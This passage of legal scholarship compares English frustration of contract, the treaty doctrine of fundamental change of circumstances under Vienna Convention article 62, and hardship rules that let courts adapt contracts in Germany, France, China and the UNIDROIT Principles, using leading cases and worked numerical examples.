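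Lord Reid raised a difficulty with applying frustration to gradual change. A fire or a cancelled procession happens on a particular date, but a labour shortage gets worse week by week. If the contract had ended, it must have ended at some moment, and he could find none at which the firm could have told the council that the job had become a different one. He did not rule out frustration by slow change, but a party relying on it has to say when it happened.

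### Brexit and the empty headquarters

The European Medicines Agency, which regulates medicines for the European Union, had its headquarters at Canary Wharf in London. In 2011 it agreed to take a 25-year lease there with no right to end it early. After the United Kingdom voted to leave the Union, EU legislation required the agency to move to Amsterdam. The agency told its landlord that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease. Rent and service charges were about €17.7 million in 2017, and the lease ran until 2039.

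The agency argued that EU law would leave it without the power to use or pay for a building outside the Union. Marcus Smith held that the agency kept that power, that English law would disregard such a lack of power anyway, and that any frustration would have been self-induced. The agency also argued that both sides had intended the building to serve as its headquarters for the full term.

The landlord replied that frustration is only a matter of interpreting the contract. Marcus Smith disagreed, because even a careful contract may not deal with an unforeseen event, and the parties may share a purpose that they never wrote down. But he found no such purpose here. The agency had asked for a right to leave early, the landlord had refused, and the agency had accepted the long term and received generous rent incentives. The lease also set out in detail how the agency could transfer or sublet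 the whole building if it left for any reason.

Much of the decision depends on how one describes the event. Marcus Smith accepted that Brexit was not relevantly foreseeable in 2011. But he held that the real event was the agency's involuntary departure from its building, which was foreseeable over 25 years and which the lease covered. A judge can make nearly any event foreseeable by describing it broadly enough. The King's illness, for example, could be described as "a public event that does not take place on the day". The broad description is fair here because the lease itself dealt with departure in general terms. Without such a clause, a judge would have little guidance in choosing a description, and that choice could decide the outcome.

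According to the law firm Wallace's *Brexit* (2019), the agency appealed in April 2019. It then sublet the building to the office company WeWork, and the Court of Appeal never ruled on the case.

### All or nothing

A frustrated contract ends automatically when the frustrating event happens, whether or not either party wants it to. The court has no power to lower the agency's rent, shorten the lease or give a builder a higher price, so Marcus Smith could only hold the agency to the full rent or release it completely. Judges in some other countries may adapt a contract in cases of hardship.

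A contract ended by frustration also does not revive when the obstacle disappears. The government lifted the lighting ban in November 1943, when Goodman's lease still had about ten months to run, but the California court held that the ban had ended the lease, not just suspended it. Nobody could have known in 1942 how long the ban would last, and business people had to make decisions without knowing.

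Discharging a contract for frustration can reverse how the parties divided risk. Lord Justice Rix, whom Marcus Smith quoted, gave the example of a ship hired for a period. The hirer ordinarily bears the whole risk of delay and pays even while the ship sits idle. If the delay becomes long enough to frustrate the contract, the hirer stops paying and the owner bears the rest of the loss. Rix therefore thought that judges should check whether the result would be just before they declare a contract frustrated.

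### Dividing the money under the 1943 Act

*Chandler v Webster* (1904), another coronation case, shows how harsh the old English rule on advance payments could be. A man had hired a room on Pall Mall for £141 15s and paid £100. He could not recover the £100, and he also had to pay the rest because it had fallen due before the procession was cancelled. The main difference between his case and Henry's was when the balance was due.

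The *Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943* now governs such payments. New Zealand copied it almost word for word a year later, according to Te Ara's *Frustrated Contracts Act 1944*. Under section 1(2), a party can recover money it paid before the discharge and no longer owes money that had fallen due by then. If the other side had spent money on performing the contract, the court may let it keep or collect some or all of that amount, up to the total paid or due before the discharge.

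Suppose a theatre orders a stage set for £10,000. It has paid £4,000 in advance, and another £2,000 is due but unpaid, when an event frustrates the contract. If the builder has spent nothing, it returns the £4,000. If it has spent £3,000, the court may let it keep up to £3,000 of the £4,000. If it has spent £7,000, it can receive at most £6,000, the total of the sums paid and due. A builder who had agreed to take the whole price on completion would get nothing under this subsection, however much it had spent.

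Such a builder might still have a claim under section 1(3), which deals with benefits other than money. If it had already delivered painted scenery worth £1,500 to the theatre, the court could award it a just sum of up to £1,500. The court must consider how the frustrating event affected the benefit, so it may award little or nothing if a fire destroyed the scenery along with the theatre.

If the Act had applied in 1902, Henry could have recovered his £25, less whatever the court allowed for Krell's expenses. Those were probably slight, so Krell would have ended up with little or nothing. The Act improves on the old rule but does not share losses evenly. It protects spending only up to the amount of the advance payments or the value of a benefit, and the court may award less. It also does not help a party like Hutton or Davis Contractors, whose contract was never frustrated.

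### Rigidity and certainty

The main objection to the English approach is that a small difference in the facts can shift the entire loss from one party to the other. Hutton owed the full hire for a trip that had lost its main attraction, while Henry owed nothing more for his rooms. If the court could have reduced Hutton's bill, it would not have needed to decide whether the review was the foundation of the contract or only one of its attractions. The severity of the remedy also makes relief harder to get. Lord Justice Bingham reasoned, in a passage Marcus Smith adopted, that courts must keep frustration within very narrow limits because it ends the contract. Parties with serious but incomplete losses therefore get no help from the doctrine.

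Lord Radcliffe defended the doctrine's narrow limits in *Davis*. He sympathised with the builder, but said that if an unfair price were enough to frustrate a contract, there would be "an untold range of contractual obligations rendered uncertain". In the same case, Lord Somervell quoted an earlier description of most forward contracts as "a form of commercial insurance". The parties fix in advance who will bear each risk, and an insurer cannot cancel a policy because the house has burned down. At Canary Wharf, the landlord had relied on the rent to finance the building. Builders who want protection against labour shortages can ask for a clause, as Davis did, and owners can charge for it or refuse.

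This argument supports a high threshold better than it supports an all-or-nothing remedy. The threshold determines how many contracts are at risk, and a court could keep it unchanged while dividing losses more evenly in the few cases that meet it. The law is also less certain than it seems. Lord Radcliffe said that a court must often act on "a general impression of what its rule requires", and Rix's list of relevant factors includes the contract's wording and what the parties expected and assumed about risk. English law is predictable here mainly because claims of frustration rarely succeed.

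## Clausula rebus sic stantibus: fundamental change in the law of treaties

States can seek release from a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally, but they succeed even less often than parties who plead frustration in English courts. The rule descends from the *clausula rebus sic stantibus*, a condition supposedly implied in every promise, under which the promise binds only while circumstances remain as they were at the time it was made. Moral philosophers had the idea more than a thousand years before lawyers made it a rule.

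### From philosophy to church law

Cicero wrote in 44 BC that if a man leaves a sword with a friend and goes mad before asking for it back, the friend should refuse. About a century later, in *On Benefits*, Seneca imagined promising to speak for someone in court and then learning that the case would damage his own father. He wrote that he could be held to his word only if everything was as it had been when he promised. Both men were describing how a decent person behaves, and Roman law had no general rule to that effect.

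Gratian's collection of church law, from about 1140, included the story of the sword, and an early thirteenth-century commentary added that every promise carries an unspoken condition that circumstances stay the same. Scholars of Roman law drew a similar maxim from a few ancient passages. Church lawyers also insisted that informal promises were binding, which Roman law had generally denied, and the rule that agreements must be kept (*pacta sunt servanda*) owes much to them. Zimmermann's *Römisches Recht und Römische Kirche* (2019) credits both pagan Rome and the Christian Church with shaping European contract law. It makes sense that the strict rule and its exception developed together, because a court that enforces more promises will also face more that it would be wrong to enforce.

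Jurists disagreed about how widely the condition applied. *The will of the testator and the clausula "rebus sic stantibus"* describes one jurist who applied it only to one-sided acts such as wills, not to agreements between two parties. The distinction has some appeal, since the other party to a contract has usually given something in return. The condition became a permanent part of the rules for interpreting wills and passed from there into later civil law.

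### Why the codes dropped it and states kept it

If every promise held only while circumstances stayed the same, a party who regretted a bargain could nearly always point to some change, and the other side could not know whether the promise was binding. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius saw this danger in 1625 and refused to read such a condition into a promise unless the existing state of affairs was plainly the only reason for making it.

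Bavaria's code of 1756 still recognised the clausula, but the French Civil Code of 1804 left it out and gave lawful agreements the force of law between the parties. In Germany, the jurist Bernhard Windscheid tried to revive the idea in 1850 as an unstated "presupposition" behind a contract. The drafters of the German Civil Code, which took effect in 1900, rejected his theory because they feared it would make trade less secure. Many national laws have since allowed relief for hardship again.

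The idea survived between states, partly because many treaties have no end date and no legislature can amend them. But there was usually no judge to reject a bad claim. In 1870, while France and Prussia were at war, Russia announced that it would no longer obey the 1856 treaty's ban on its warships in the Black Sea, citing changes since then. The other powers met in London and declared that no state could release itself from a treaty without the others' consent, but they agreed to lift the ban.

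### Article 62, clause by clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, replaced the implied condition with a rule that applies regardless of the parties' unstated intentions. Under article 62, a fundamental change of circumstances "may not be invoked" to end a treaty or withdraw from it unless the change meets every condition in the article (FCDO, 1980). The state that wants to leave must establish each condition.

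Circumstances must have changed from those that existed when the states concluded the treaty, and the change must be one "not foreseen by the parties". Read literally, this excludes only changes the parties actually foresaw. An English or American judge would also consider what they should have foreseen, so the wording is slightly more generous than the tests for frustration.

The old circumstances must also have been "an essential basis of the consent of the parties". Because "parties" is plural, one government's private reason for signing is not enough, just as Henry's wish to see the coronation procession would not have been enough if Krell had known nothing about it.

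Finally, the effect of the change must be "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed". This condition concerns only what a state still has to do. Suppose a state rents a naval base abroad and the base later loses all military value. The state still owes the same rent, so its obligation has not changed, even though it now gets nothing useful in return. On a literal reading, Henry would have lost too, because he owed the same £50 before and after the King fell ill. In this respect, Article 62 is closer to Lord Radcliffe's "radically different" test than to *Krell v Henry*.

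Two exclusions apply even when a change meets all these conditions. A state cannot use the plea against a treaty that establishes a boundary, presumably because reopening borders risks war. It also cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of an international obligation owed to another party, which is the treaty version of the general bar on self-induced change. Afghanistan and Morocco declared that the boundary exclusion did not protect unequal treaties or treaties contrary to self-determination. Argentina objected to both declarations and also rejected the idea that changed circumstances could end a treaty.

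A state that meets the conditions may suspend the treaty instead of ending it. Article 62 does not allow anyone to rewrite the treaty.

### Notice, objection and conciliation

Unlike a frustrated English contract, a treaty does not end automatically when circumstances change. Under article 65, a state that invokes a change must notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, article 67 allows the state to carry out the proposal through a formal written instrument. Article 68 allows it to revoke the notice or instrument at any time before that document takes effect.

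If another party objects, both sides must seek a solution by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they find none within 12 months, a dispute about changed circumstances goes to conciliation under article 66. Each side appoints two conciliators, the four choose a fifth as chairman, and the commission then has 12 months to report. Allowing 60 days for each round of appointments, the process can take about 28 months from the first objection, and the report is only a recommendation. Article 66 gives either side access to the International Court of Justice only when the dispute concerns *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no treaty may override.

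This procedure matters because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only when the states concerned have consented. Without it, the state that wants to leave would judge its own claim. The procedure makes that state give reasons, allow time for a reply and listen to outsiders, although the dispute may remain unresolved if the state rejects the conciliators' advice. Denmark and Finland thought the safeguard so important that, if another state opts out of article 66, they refuse to be bound towards it by the provisions whose disputes the article would have covered.

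### Fisheries Jurisdiction

Britain and Iceland settled a fishing dispute in 1961 by exchanging notes. Britain recognised an exclusive Icelandic fishing zone of 12 nautical miles and agreed to withdraw its boats over three years. Iceland said it would keep working to extend the zone, promised six months' notice of any extension, and agreed that either side could take a resulting dispute to the International Court of Justice. Britain sued in April 1972, when Iceland moved to extend the zone to 50 miles. Iceland refused to appear, so the judges pieced together its arguments from letters and official statements.

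The International Court of Justice's 1973 judgment in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case* decided only whether the Court could hear the dispute. Iceland argued, among other things, that the law had changed. It had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in exchange for British recognition of a 12-mile zone, and by 1971 such zones were so widely accepted that the recognition was worthless. The judges allowed that this motive might have disappeared. But the notes recording the agreement were also meant to provide a way of testing later claims, and that purpose remained. Iceland had also already received what it had been promised, including the departure of the British boats.

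Iceland also argued that modern fleets could catch far more fish, which threatened a nation that depended on fishing. Britain replied that a fall in the number of trawlers had offset improvements in them, and that the annual catch of bottom-dwelling fish had changed little since 1960. The Court did not decide who was right. It treated article 62 as largely a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. It then asked whether the change had transformed the particular obligation to let the Court decide disputes about wider fishing limits, and found that this obligation had "remained precisely what it was in 1961". The judges held by 14 votes to one that they had jurisdiction.

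The decision is therefore narrower than it looks. Larger catches might have been a reason to revise the fishing limits, but they had no bearing on who should settle disputes about those limits. If a change of circumstances could cancel the clause that appoints the judge, a state could escape review just by claiming that circumstances had changed.

### Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, to generate electricity, control floods and improve navigation. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros, on its own stretch of the river, in May 1989 and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute, Variant C, which it could complete without Hungarian help. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May. That October, Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 percent of the Danube's water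 into its own canal.

Hungary argued before the International Court of Justice (1997) that several circumstances had changed. It said the treaty had been a vehicle for "socialist integration", which no longer existed. Both countries had moved to market economies, and a unilateral scheme was about to replace the joint one. Hungary also claimed that a treaty consistent with environmental protection had become "a prescription for environmental disaster". It also cited the project's declining profitability and new environmental science and law.

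The Court rejected all of this. The politics of 1977 were relevant to the treaty, but the treaty was about energy, floods and shipping, and neither communism nor the economic system was an essential basis of the parties' consent to those aims. The project might have looked less profitable in 1992, but not by enough to radically transform the parties' obligations. The judges did not think the new environmental developments had been "completely unforeseen", because articles 15, 19 and 20 of the treaty already required the parties to protect water quality, nature and fishing and allowed them to take new knowledge into account. Even taken together, the changes failed the test. The Court added that article 62's negative wording confines the plea to exceptional cases.

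The reasoning about the environment is partly persuasive. Parties who include a way to adapt their treaty have expected change, and should use it before they leave. But those articles worked only if both governments agreed, and they had failed to agree for years. Hungary wanted work to stop while experts studied the environmental risks, and Czechoslovakia refused. The Court could not blame only one side for the failure, so it sent both back to negotiate under the treaty, which neither had obeyed.

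Hungary's other arguments also failed. It claimed that performance had become impossible, but article 61 requires the permanent loss of something indispensable to the treaty, and in 1968 the states drafting the convention had declined to extend it to serious financial difficulty. The judges also held that Hungary had damaged its right to terminate by abandoning its share of the work first. They found the termination premature because Hungary gave only six days' notice and ended the treaty before Czechoslovakia had diverted any water.

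### Racke and the claim that the plea never succeeds

*A. Racke (External relations)* (1998) is the main counterexample to the claim, often made by lawyers, that no court has ever accepted a plea of fundamental change. The case concerned the import duty on wine and was decided by the Court of Justice of the European Communities, now called the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The European Economic Community agreed in 1980 to reduce tariffs on Yugoslav goods. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war and a ceasefire broken, the Community's Council suspended the agreement with immediate effect. Racke, a German importer, had brought in wine from Kosovo and claimed the lower duty. When customs officers demanded the full rate, Racke argued that the suspension broke international law.

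The German court that referred the case found article 62's last condition difficult to satisfy, because war had destroyed the political basis of the agreement but the Community's obligation to charge a lower tariff on wine had not changed. The European judges answered that the rule does not require performance to be impossible, and that there was "no point" in granting preferences to stimulate trade with a country that was breaking up. They also held that peace in Yugoslavia and institutions there capable of carrying out the agreement had been essential to it. This reasoning is much closer to *Krell v Henry* than to a literal reading of article 62, because the obligation had lost its purpose without becoming more burdensome.

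The judges in *Racke* asked only whether the Council had made a "manifest" error, citing the complexity and vagueness of the rules. That was an easier question than whether the Council had violated customary law, though Kokott and Hoffmeister, in *A. Racke GMBH & Co. v. Hauptzollamt Mainz*, summarise the ruling as a finding that it had not. The judges were also reviewing an institution of their own Community, at the request of a wine merchant, with no Yugoslav government in court to argue the other side. Little was at stake in the suspension itself, because either party could end the agreement on six months' notice and the Council decided to end it two weeks later.

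The common statement is wrong as it stands, because a court upheld a suspension on this ground in *Racke*. That decision is consistent with the narrower statement that the International Court of Justice has never released a state from a treaty because of changed circumstances.

The two courts also differed over procedure. In the Danube case, Hungary and Slovakia agreed that articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect customary law, and the International Court of Justice drew from them a duty to consult and negotiate in good faith. The European judges held that the specific steps in article 65 were not customary law and so did not bind the Community. One can reconcile these positions by treating good faith as the binding rule and article 65's three-month wait as a detail. The results are harder to reconcile, because Hungary's prime minister had threatened termination in February 1992, three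 months before it was due to take effect, while the Community's warnings began only about five weeks before it acted.

### Recent uses of the plea

Boyd's *Changing Circumstances and the Crisis of International Law* connects the doctrine with the vulnerability of treaties during overlapping crises. One example is the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. Its "sunset clause" continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes fundamental change as a well-established ground for leaving a treaty, but only in exceptional circumstances. A state that used fundamental change to escape the sunset clause would face a problem like Iceland's, since the clause was written to apply after a state has changed its mind.

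In July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. It argued that Russia's full-scale war was a fundamental change that it could not have foreseen when it ratified the convention in 2005. The convention has its own withdrawal clause, but a state at war that uses it stays bound until the war ends. This counts against Ukraine's argument, because it suggests that the parties had thought about war and wanted the ban to continue through it. Ukraine can reply that nobody had a war of this kind in mind. As with Brexit and the medicines agency's lease, much depends on how broadly the event is described.

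## Hardship: when a court may rewrite the bargain

In Germany, France, China and several other countries, a judge can rewrite a contract when later events have upset the balance between what each side gives and what it receives. Lawyers call this ground for relief hardship. The party seeking relief can still perform, but at a far higher cost, or for a far smaller return, than the parties expected. Neither the English law of frustration nor article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a judge rewrite an agreement. German judges developed the modern power in the early 1920s, when inflation destroyed the country's currency.

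### The German inflation

German prices reached 35 times their pre-war level by the end of 1921 and 1,475 times a year later, according to Rösler's *Hardship in German Codified Private Law* (2007). The mark eventually fell to a trillionth of its former value. Anyone who owed a fixed sum could pay it off with nearly worthless money, and creditors had no obvious remedy under the Civil Code because its drafters had left out the old clausula.

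The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, at first treated ruinously expensive performance as impossible. That released sellers from their contracts but did not get them a fair price. The court took another approach in *RGZ 103, 328* (1922). A partner in a spinning mill had agreed in May 1919 to transfer his share on 1 January 1920 for half the price and receive the other half early in 1921. By the start of 1920 the mark had lost 80 percent of its purchasing power, and the buyer still wanted the share at the old price. The judges held that a fall in the value of the price could be a fundamental change if both sides had taken the balance between price and share for granted, and that a court should try to adjust such a contract before ending it.

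German courts drew on the legal scholar Paul Oertmann's 1921 theory of the "basis of the transaction" (*Geschäftsgrundlage*). They define that basis as an assumption that both parties share, or that one party holds and the other can see and does not object to. Windscheid's earlier theory of "presupposition" was looser because, as Rösler explains, it let a party rely on an assumption that the other side had no way of knowing about.

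People who had lent money lost even more than sellers did. In *RGZ 107, 78* (1923), a lender had held a 13,000-mark mortgage since 1913 on land in German South-West Africa, now Namibia. When the debt fell due in 1920, the landowner transferred 18,980 paper marks to cover the loan and overdue interest, then sued to have the mortgage removed from the land register. The cost of living had risen tenfold by then, so 13,000 marks bought about as much as 1,300 had before. The lower courts ruled for the landowner.

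The Reichsgericht reversed that result in November 1923. Its judges reasoned that the legislators who made banknotes legal tender had assumed the notes would keep their value. The currency laws therefore had to give way to section 242 of the Code, which requires debtors to perform in good faith. The judges also noted that such a borrower usually owned land whose price in paper marks had risen sharply. But they refused to set a general rate of revaluation. A lower court would have to consider the land's value, the borrower's means, the public charges on the land and any rent lost to tenant protection laws.

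This was a bold use of a general clause against specific statutes. *Private Equity, Social Inequity* (Hughes, 1983) argues that German judges had tried to apply the code exactly before the war, but by 1924 had made their own idea of equity the final guarantee of justice. Parliament then took over the question with a 1925 law that revalued most mortgages at 25 percent of their value in gold, so a lender owed 13,000 gold marks would get 3,250. The flat rate ignored every factor on the judges' list, but the courts could hardly have examined every mortgage in the country.

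### Section 313 of the German Civil Code

The doctrine rested on court decisions until 1 January 2002, when section 313 of the Civil Code took effect. A party can demand adaptation if the circumstances on which the contract was based have changed fundamentally, and if the parties would have made a different contract, or none, had they foreseen the change. It must also be unreasonable to hold that party to the original terms, given how the contract or the law distributes the risk. A shared assumption that was false from the start also counts as a change. Rösler's example is the sale of a painting that both sides attributed to another artist but turned out to be a far more valuable work by Wilhelm Leibl.

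A party can end the contract only if adaptation is impossible or would be too hard on one side. Unlike frustration in England, hardship in Germany has no automatic effect, so the contract stands until the burdened party makes a claim. Courts turn to section 313 only after considering the contract's clauses and the rules on impossibility.

German lawyers explain the line between hardship and impossibility with the story of a ring that falls into a lake before the seller can hand it over. The seller could drain the lake, but the cost would be out of all proportion to the buyer's interest in the ring, so section 275 lets the seller refuse. But when the price of oil soars, the oil becomes more valuable to the buyer as well as more expensive for the seller. Delivering it wastes nothing, and section 313 governs the remaining dispute over whether the old price is still fair.

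Judges apply the doctrine sparingly. After the oil crisis of 1973, an importer refused to keep supplying a city at the agreed price. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against it in 1978. The importer had accepted a fixed price, had not built up stocks when the crisis became apparent, and had only two and a half months of the contract left. *Fundamental Alteration of the Contractual Equilibrium under Hardship Exemption* (Girsberger and Zapolskis, 2012) describes another German case, in which builders who had promised to heat family homes were losing nearly 60,000 Deutschmarks a year because coal prices had risen. The court refused relief because the business was large enough to absorb the loss.

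### France and China

For 140 years, French civil courts refused to adapt contracts. Under an agreement of 1567, landowners in Provence paid a small fixed fee for water from the Craponne canal. By the nineteenth century the fee no longer covered the canal's upkeep, and the appeal court at Aix raised it. In *Canal de Craponne* (1876), France's highest civil court overturned the increase. It held that judges may not alter an agreement because times have changed, even if the change seems fair.

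France's administrative courts, which deal with public contracts, were more flexible. In 1916 the highest of them, the Conseil d'État, allowed an adjustment for the company that supplied Bordeaux with gas, because its bankruptcy would have cut off the city's supply. The judges were protecting gas users as much as the company, which helps to explain why the civil courts did not follow them.

Article 1195 of the French Civil Code ended the *Craponne* rule for contracts made from 1 October 2016. If an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous for a party that had not accepted the risk, that party can ask to renegotiate but must keep performing in the meantime. If the talks fail, the parties can agree to end the contract or jointly ask a judge to adapt it. If they cannot agree on either within a reasonable time, one party can ask the judge to revise or end the contract. A milder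 reform draft from 2005 would have let a judge order negotiations, and let either party end the contract if those failed without bad faith, but it would not have let the judge impose new terms.

Article 533 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, is similar. The change must affect the basic conditions of the contract, have been unforeseeable and go beyond ordinary commercial risk, and continued performance must be clearly unfair to one party. That party may seek to renegotiate, and if the talks fail, a court or arbitral tribunal may modify or end the contract.

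French parties who don't want a judge to rewrite their contract can exclude article 1195. In 2023, China's Supreme People's Court barred parties from excluding article 533. Rösler also treats Germany's section 313 as mandatory, although parties there can still agree on who bears a particular risk.

### The UNIDROIT procedure, with an example

Articles 6.2.1 to 6.2.3 of the UNIDROIT Principles set out a detailed model of the whole process. In a note on the COVID-19 pandemic, UNIDROIT (2020) lists France, Russia, Argentina and Brazil among the countries whose codes borrowed from its articles on hardship and force majeure. China borrowed only from the article on force majeure, which excuses a party when an outside event has prevented it from performing.

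Suppose a factory agrees to supply 100 tons of steel pipe a month for four years at €1,000 a ton. Each ton costs €900 to make. After two years the government unexpectedly introduces safety rules for steel production, the factory's cost doubles to €1,800, and the market price of pipe rises to €1,900.

The factory starts at a disadvantage, because under article 6.2.1 a party must perform even when performance has become more onerous. The official commentary, UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6*, gives the example of a carrier that may not charge 5 percent more just because fuel prices have risen. Under article 6.2.2, an event counts as hardship only if it fundamentally alters the "equilibrium of the contract", either by raising the cost of what a party gives or by reducing the value of what it gets. A doubling of costs is arguably enough.

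The factory must also meet four conditions. The event must have happened, or become known to the factory, after the factory signed the contract. The factory must have been unable to reasonably take the event into account when it signed, so its claim would probably fail if parliament was already debating the rules. The event must be beyond the factory's control. The factory must not have assumed the risk, as an insurer does when it covers losses from war. If the factory meets all four conditions, it can seek relief for the 2,400 tons it still has to deliver, on which it would lose €800 a ton, or €1.92 million. The pipe it delivered before the rules changed stays at the old price.

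Article 6.2.3 then entitles the factory to ask for renegotiation. It must do so without undue delay and give its reasons. The factory does not lose this right by asking late, but a court may take the delay as a sign that the hardship was not real. If the contract already adjusted the price for changes in the cost of materials and labour, the factory could not ask for renegotiation on those grounds, but it could still ask here because such a clause does not cover new safety rules. Both sides must negotiate in good faith, and Perillo points out that a party that breaks off talks in bad faith is liable for the other's losses.

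Asking for talks does not entitle the factory to stop deliveries, which would put pressure on the buyer before anyone had checked the claim. The factory therefore keeps losing €80,000 a month while the parties talk. Under the commentary, a party may withhold performance only in "extraordinary circumstances". Its example is a builder who may hold back extra safety equipment until the customer agrees to pay for it, but Perillo does not find those circumstances very extraordinary.

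If the parties do not agree within a reasonable time, either can go to court. A judge who finds hardship can either end the contract, setting the date and terms, or adapt it to restore the balance, if that is reasonable. The judge can also send the parties back to negotiate or leave the contract as it is.

If the judge ended this contract, the factory would escape its losses and the buyer would have to pay the market price, an extra €900 a ton. Brunner (2009), in *Force Majeure and Hardship under General Contract Principles*, makes the general point that releasing one party may only move the loss to the other. If the judge instead split the extra cost of €900 equally and set a price of €1,450, the factory would still lose €350 a ton, and the buyer would pay €450 more than agreed but €450 less than the market price. The Principles do not require an equal split. The judge has to consider how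 much risk the factory took on and how far the buyer still benefits from the pipe, so the factory may recover much less than its full loss.

### How large a change is enough

The commentary to the 1994 edition of the UNIDROIT Principles suggested that a change of 50 percent or more in the cost or value of a performance was "likely to amount to" a fundamental alteration, if the parties could measure it precisely in money. The drafters removed this sentence in 2004, after critics called the figure too low and rather arbitrary. Some pointed out that no arbitrators had granted relief for a change of only 50 percent. Others thought the figure unsuitable for countries with unstable economies.

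The guide also treated a 50 percent rise in a seller's costs the same as a 50 percent fall in the value of its payment, though the second is worse. With the rise, the seller spends €150 instead of the expected €100, while with the fall it receives half as much for the same work, which is as bad as a doubling of costs.

UNIDROIT did not replace the figure, and scholars have proposed several others. According to Girsberger and Zapolskis, Brunner suggests a cost increase of 80 to 100 percent, excluding the profit margin and adjusted for the risk each side accepted. Ingeborg Schwenzer, an expert on the UN sales convention, suggests 150 to 200 percent for international contracts. The factory in the example, whose costs rose by 100 percent, would easily have met the 1994 guide and just met Brunner's threshold, but would fail Schwenzer's. Girsberger and Zapolskis complain that the drafters left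 too much uncertainty when they dropped the number, but also advise against any universal threshold.

Arbitrators have found cost increases of 13, 30 and 44 percent too small to justify relief. They also refused relief after Indonesia's currency lost 80 percent of its value in the late 1990s, although the UNIDROIT commentary gives an unexpected 80 percent devaluation as an example of hardship. But an Italian firm building Kuwait's embassy in Algeria won compensation, by two votes to one, when the dollars it earned fell about 35 percent against the lira. Most arbitral awards are confidential, so these cases can't show how often such claims succeed.

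### How courts have used the power

In *Scafom v Lorraine Tubes* (2009), the Belgian Court of Cassation brought hardship within article 79 of the UN sales convention. Scafom, a Dutch company, had agreed to buy steel tubes from a French manufacturer, and the price of steel then rose unexpectedly by 70 percent. The contract had no clause for adjusting the price, and Scafom refused to pay more. To decide what relief the seller could have, the court looked to the UNIDROIT Principles for general principles of international trade, and concluded that the seller was entitled to renegotiation.

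The decision in *Scafom* was surprising because Belgian domestic law did not then recognise hardship. Two years earlier, Rösler had written that reading hardship into the convention as a general principle would "overstretch" it, since the conference that adopted the convention had voted down a proposal for a hardship rule. He also cited a 1997 arbitral award that had refused to treat UNIDROIT's solution as established trade practice. *Scafom* is also one of the more generous decisions on how large a change counts as hardship, since the increase was 70 percent.

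In 2011 Lithuania's Supreme Court went further and upheld a cut in a tenant's rent from 50 to 33 litas per square metre. The tenant had leased business premises until 2019, and market rents had fallen by 30 to 40 percent after the financial crisis. Girsberger and Zapolskis criticise the ruling because the fall was well under half and the tenant had not claimed to face ruin. Their criticism seems right, because the tenant would have kept the benefit if rents had risen.

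The pandemic gave German judges a harder problem, because neither landlords nor shopkeepers controlled the closures. The authorities in Saxony closed a textile shop from 19 March to 19 April 2020, and the tenant did not pay the April rent of €7,854. The appeal court in Dresden reduced the rent by about half, reasoning that both sides should share a burden that neither had caused. In January 2022 the Federal Court of Justice agreed that section 313 could apply but rejected an automatic equal split. It held that a judge must find out how far turnover fell at that shop, what the tenant did or could have done to limit the loss, and what the tenant received in state aid or insurance, and it sent the case back for those findings. The tenant does not have to prove that the full rent would have threatened its survival.

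American courts have hardly used such a power. The exception is *Aluminum Company of America v. Essex Group* (1980). In 1967 Alcoa had agreed to turn Essex's alumina into aluminium for at least 16 years. The price formula tied part of the charge to an index of wholesale prices, which the parties expected to follow Alcoa's costs. After 1973 electricity costs rose much faster than the index, and Alcoa stood to lose $60 million, while Essex resold some of the cheap metal at a large profit. A federal judge in Pennsylvania found that both sides had been mistaken about the index. He wrote a new formula that would normally give Alcoa a profit of one cent a pound, subject to the contract's original price ceiling. The companies settled while an appeal was pending, so no higher court ruled on the decision.

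Perillo, writing in the 1990s, counted one American case in which a court rewrote a contract for hardship and one in which a court compelled renegotiation. He also described law professor Richard Speidel's proposal that the party who gains from a change should have to negotiate in good faith, and perhaps accept a fair adjustment, but he found little support for it among American judges and scholars. He attributed this reluctance partly to the leading common law countries never having had inflation like Germany's.

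### The case for and against judicial adaptation

Critics doubt that judges know enough to set prices. To adapt the steel contract properly, a judge would need the factory's true costs, its expected profit and the value of the pipe to the buyer. Girsberger and Zapolskis note that firms rarely disclose their profit margins, and some never calculate a margin for a single contract. Both sides also have an incentive to give the judge figures that favour them. The judge in the Alcoa case accepted that the managers understood their business better than he did, but answered that he knew what had happened since 1967, which they had not known when they wrote the formula. That is a good reason to trust a court to adjust for past events, but it is less convincing when the new price has to last for several more years, as it did for Alcoa, because the judge cannot foresee the next change any better than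 the parties could.

The other main worry is that one ruling can unsettle many contracts. Perillo suspects that judges keep this in mind and grant relief more readily when an event has disrupted one contract than when it has disrupted thousands. The German courts granted relief in 1923 even though many contracts were affected, but by then the alternative was to let nearly every lender in the country lose everything. Rösler, who supports judicial adaptation, warns that hardship is "a dangerous instrument" if courts define it too broadly, and he points to its abuse in the Third Reich.

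Supporters reply that judges will seldom have to set prices, because the possibility encourages the parties to settle. The French government gave this reason for article 1195 in its official report on the 2016 reform. UNIDROIT likewise presents the right to renegotiate as a way to avoid lawsuits, and thought this especially important when a pandemic might flood the courts. Rösler sees no need even for a formal duty to renegotiate, since the parties will look for a solution cheaper than a trial anyway.

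The Alcoa settlement fits this account, but there is little other evidence in these cases, and parties who settle early usually leave no public record. The threat of an all-or-nothing ruling can also push parties to negotiate, and English businesses often negotiate a new contract after frustration has ended the old one. Adaptation changes the parties' bargaining positions. A buyer has little reason to offer more if it expects an English court to enforce the old price, but it may offer to share the loss now if it expects a German court to divide it.

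This argument works best when both sides can roughly predict what the judge would do. If the factory expects the judge to set a price of €1,700 and the buyer expects €1,100, each may prefer to go to court. The Dresden court's equal split would have been easy to predict and apply, but it would have given the same reduction to a shop that had recovered its losses through state aid as to one that had not. The Federal Court's approach is fairer to the individual landlord and tenant, but they need much more information to estimate the result.

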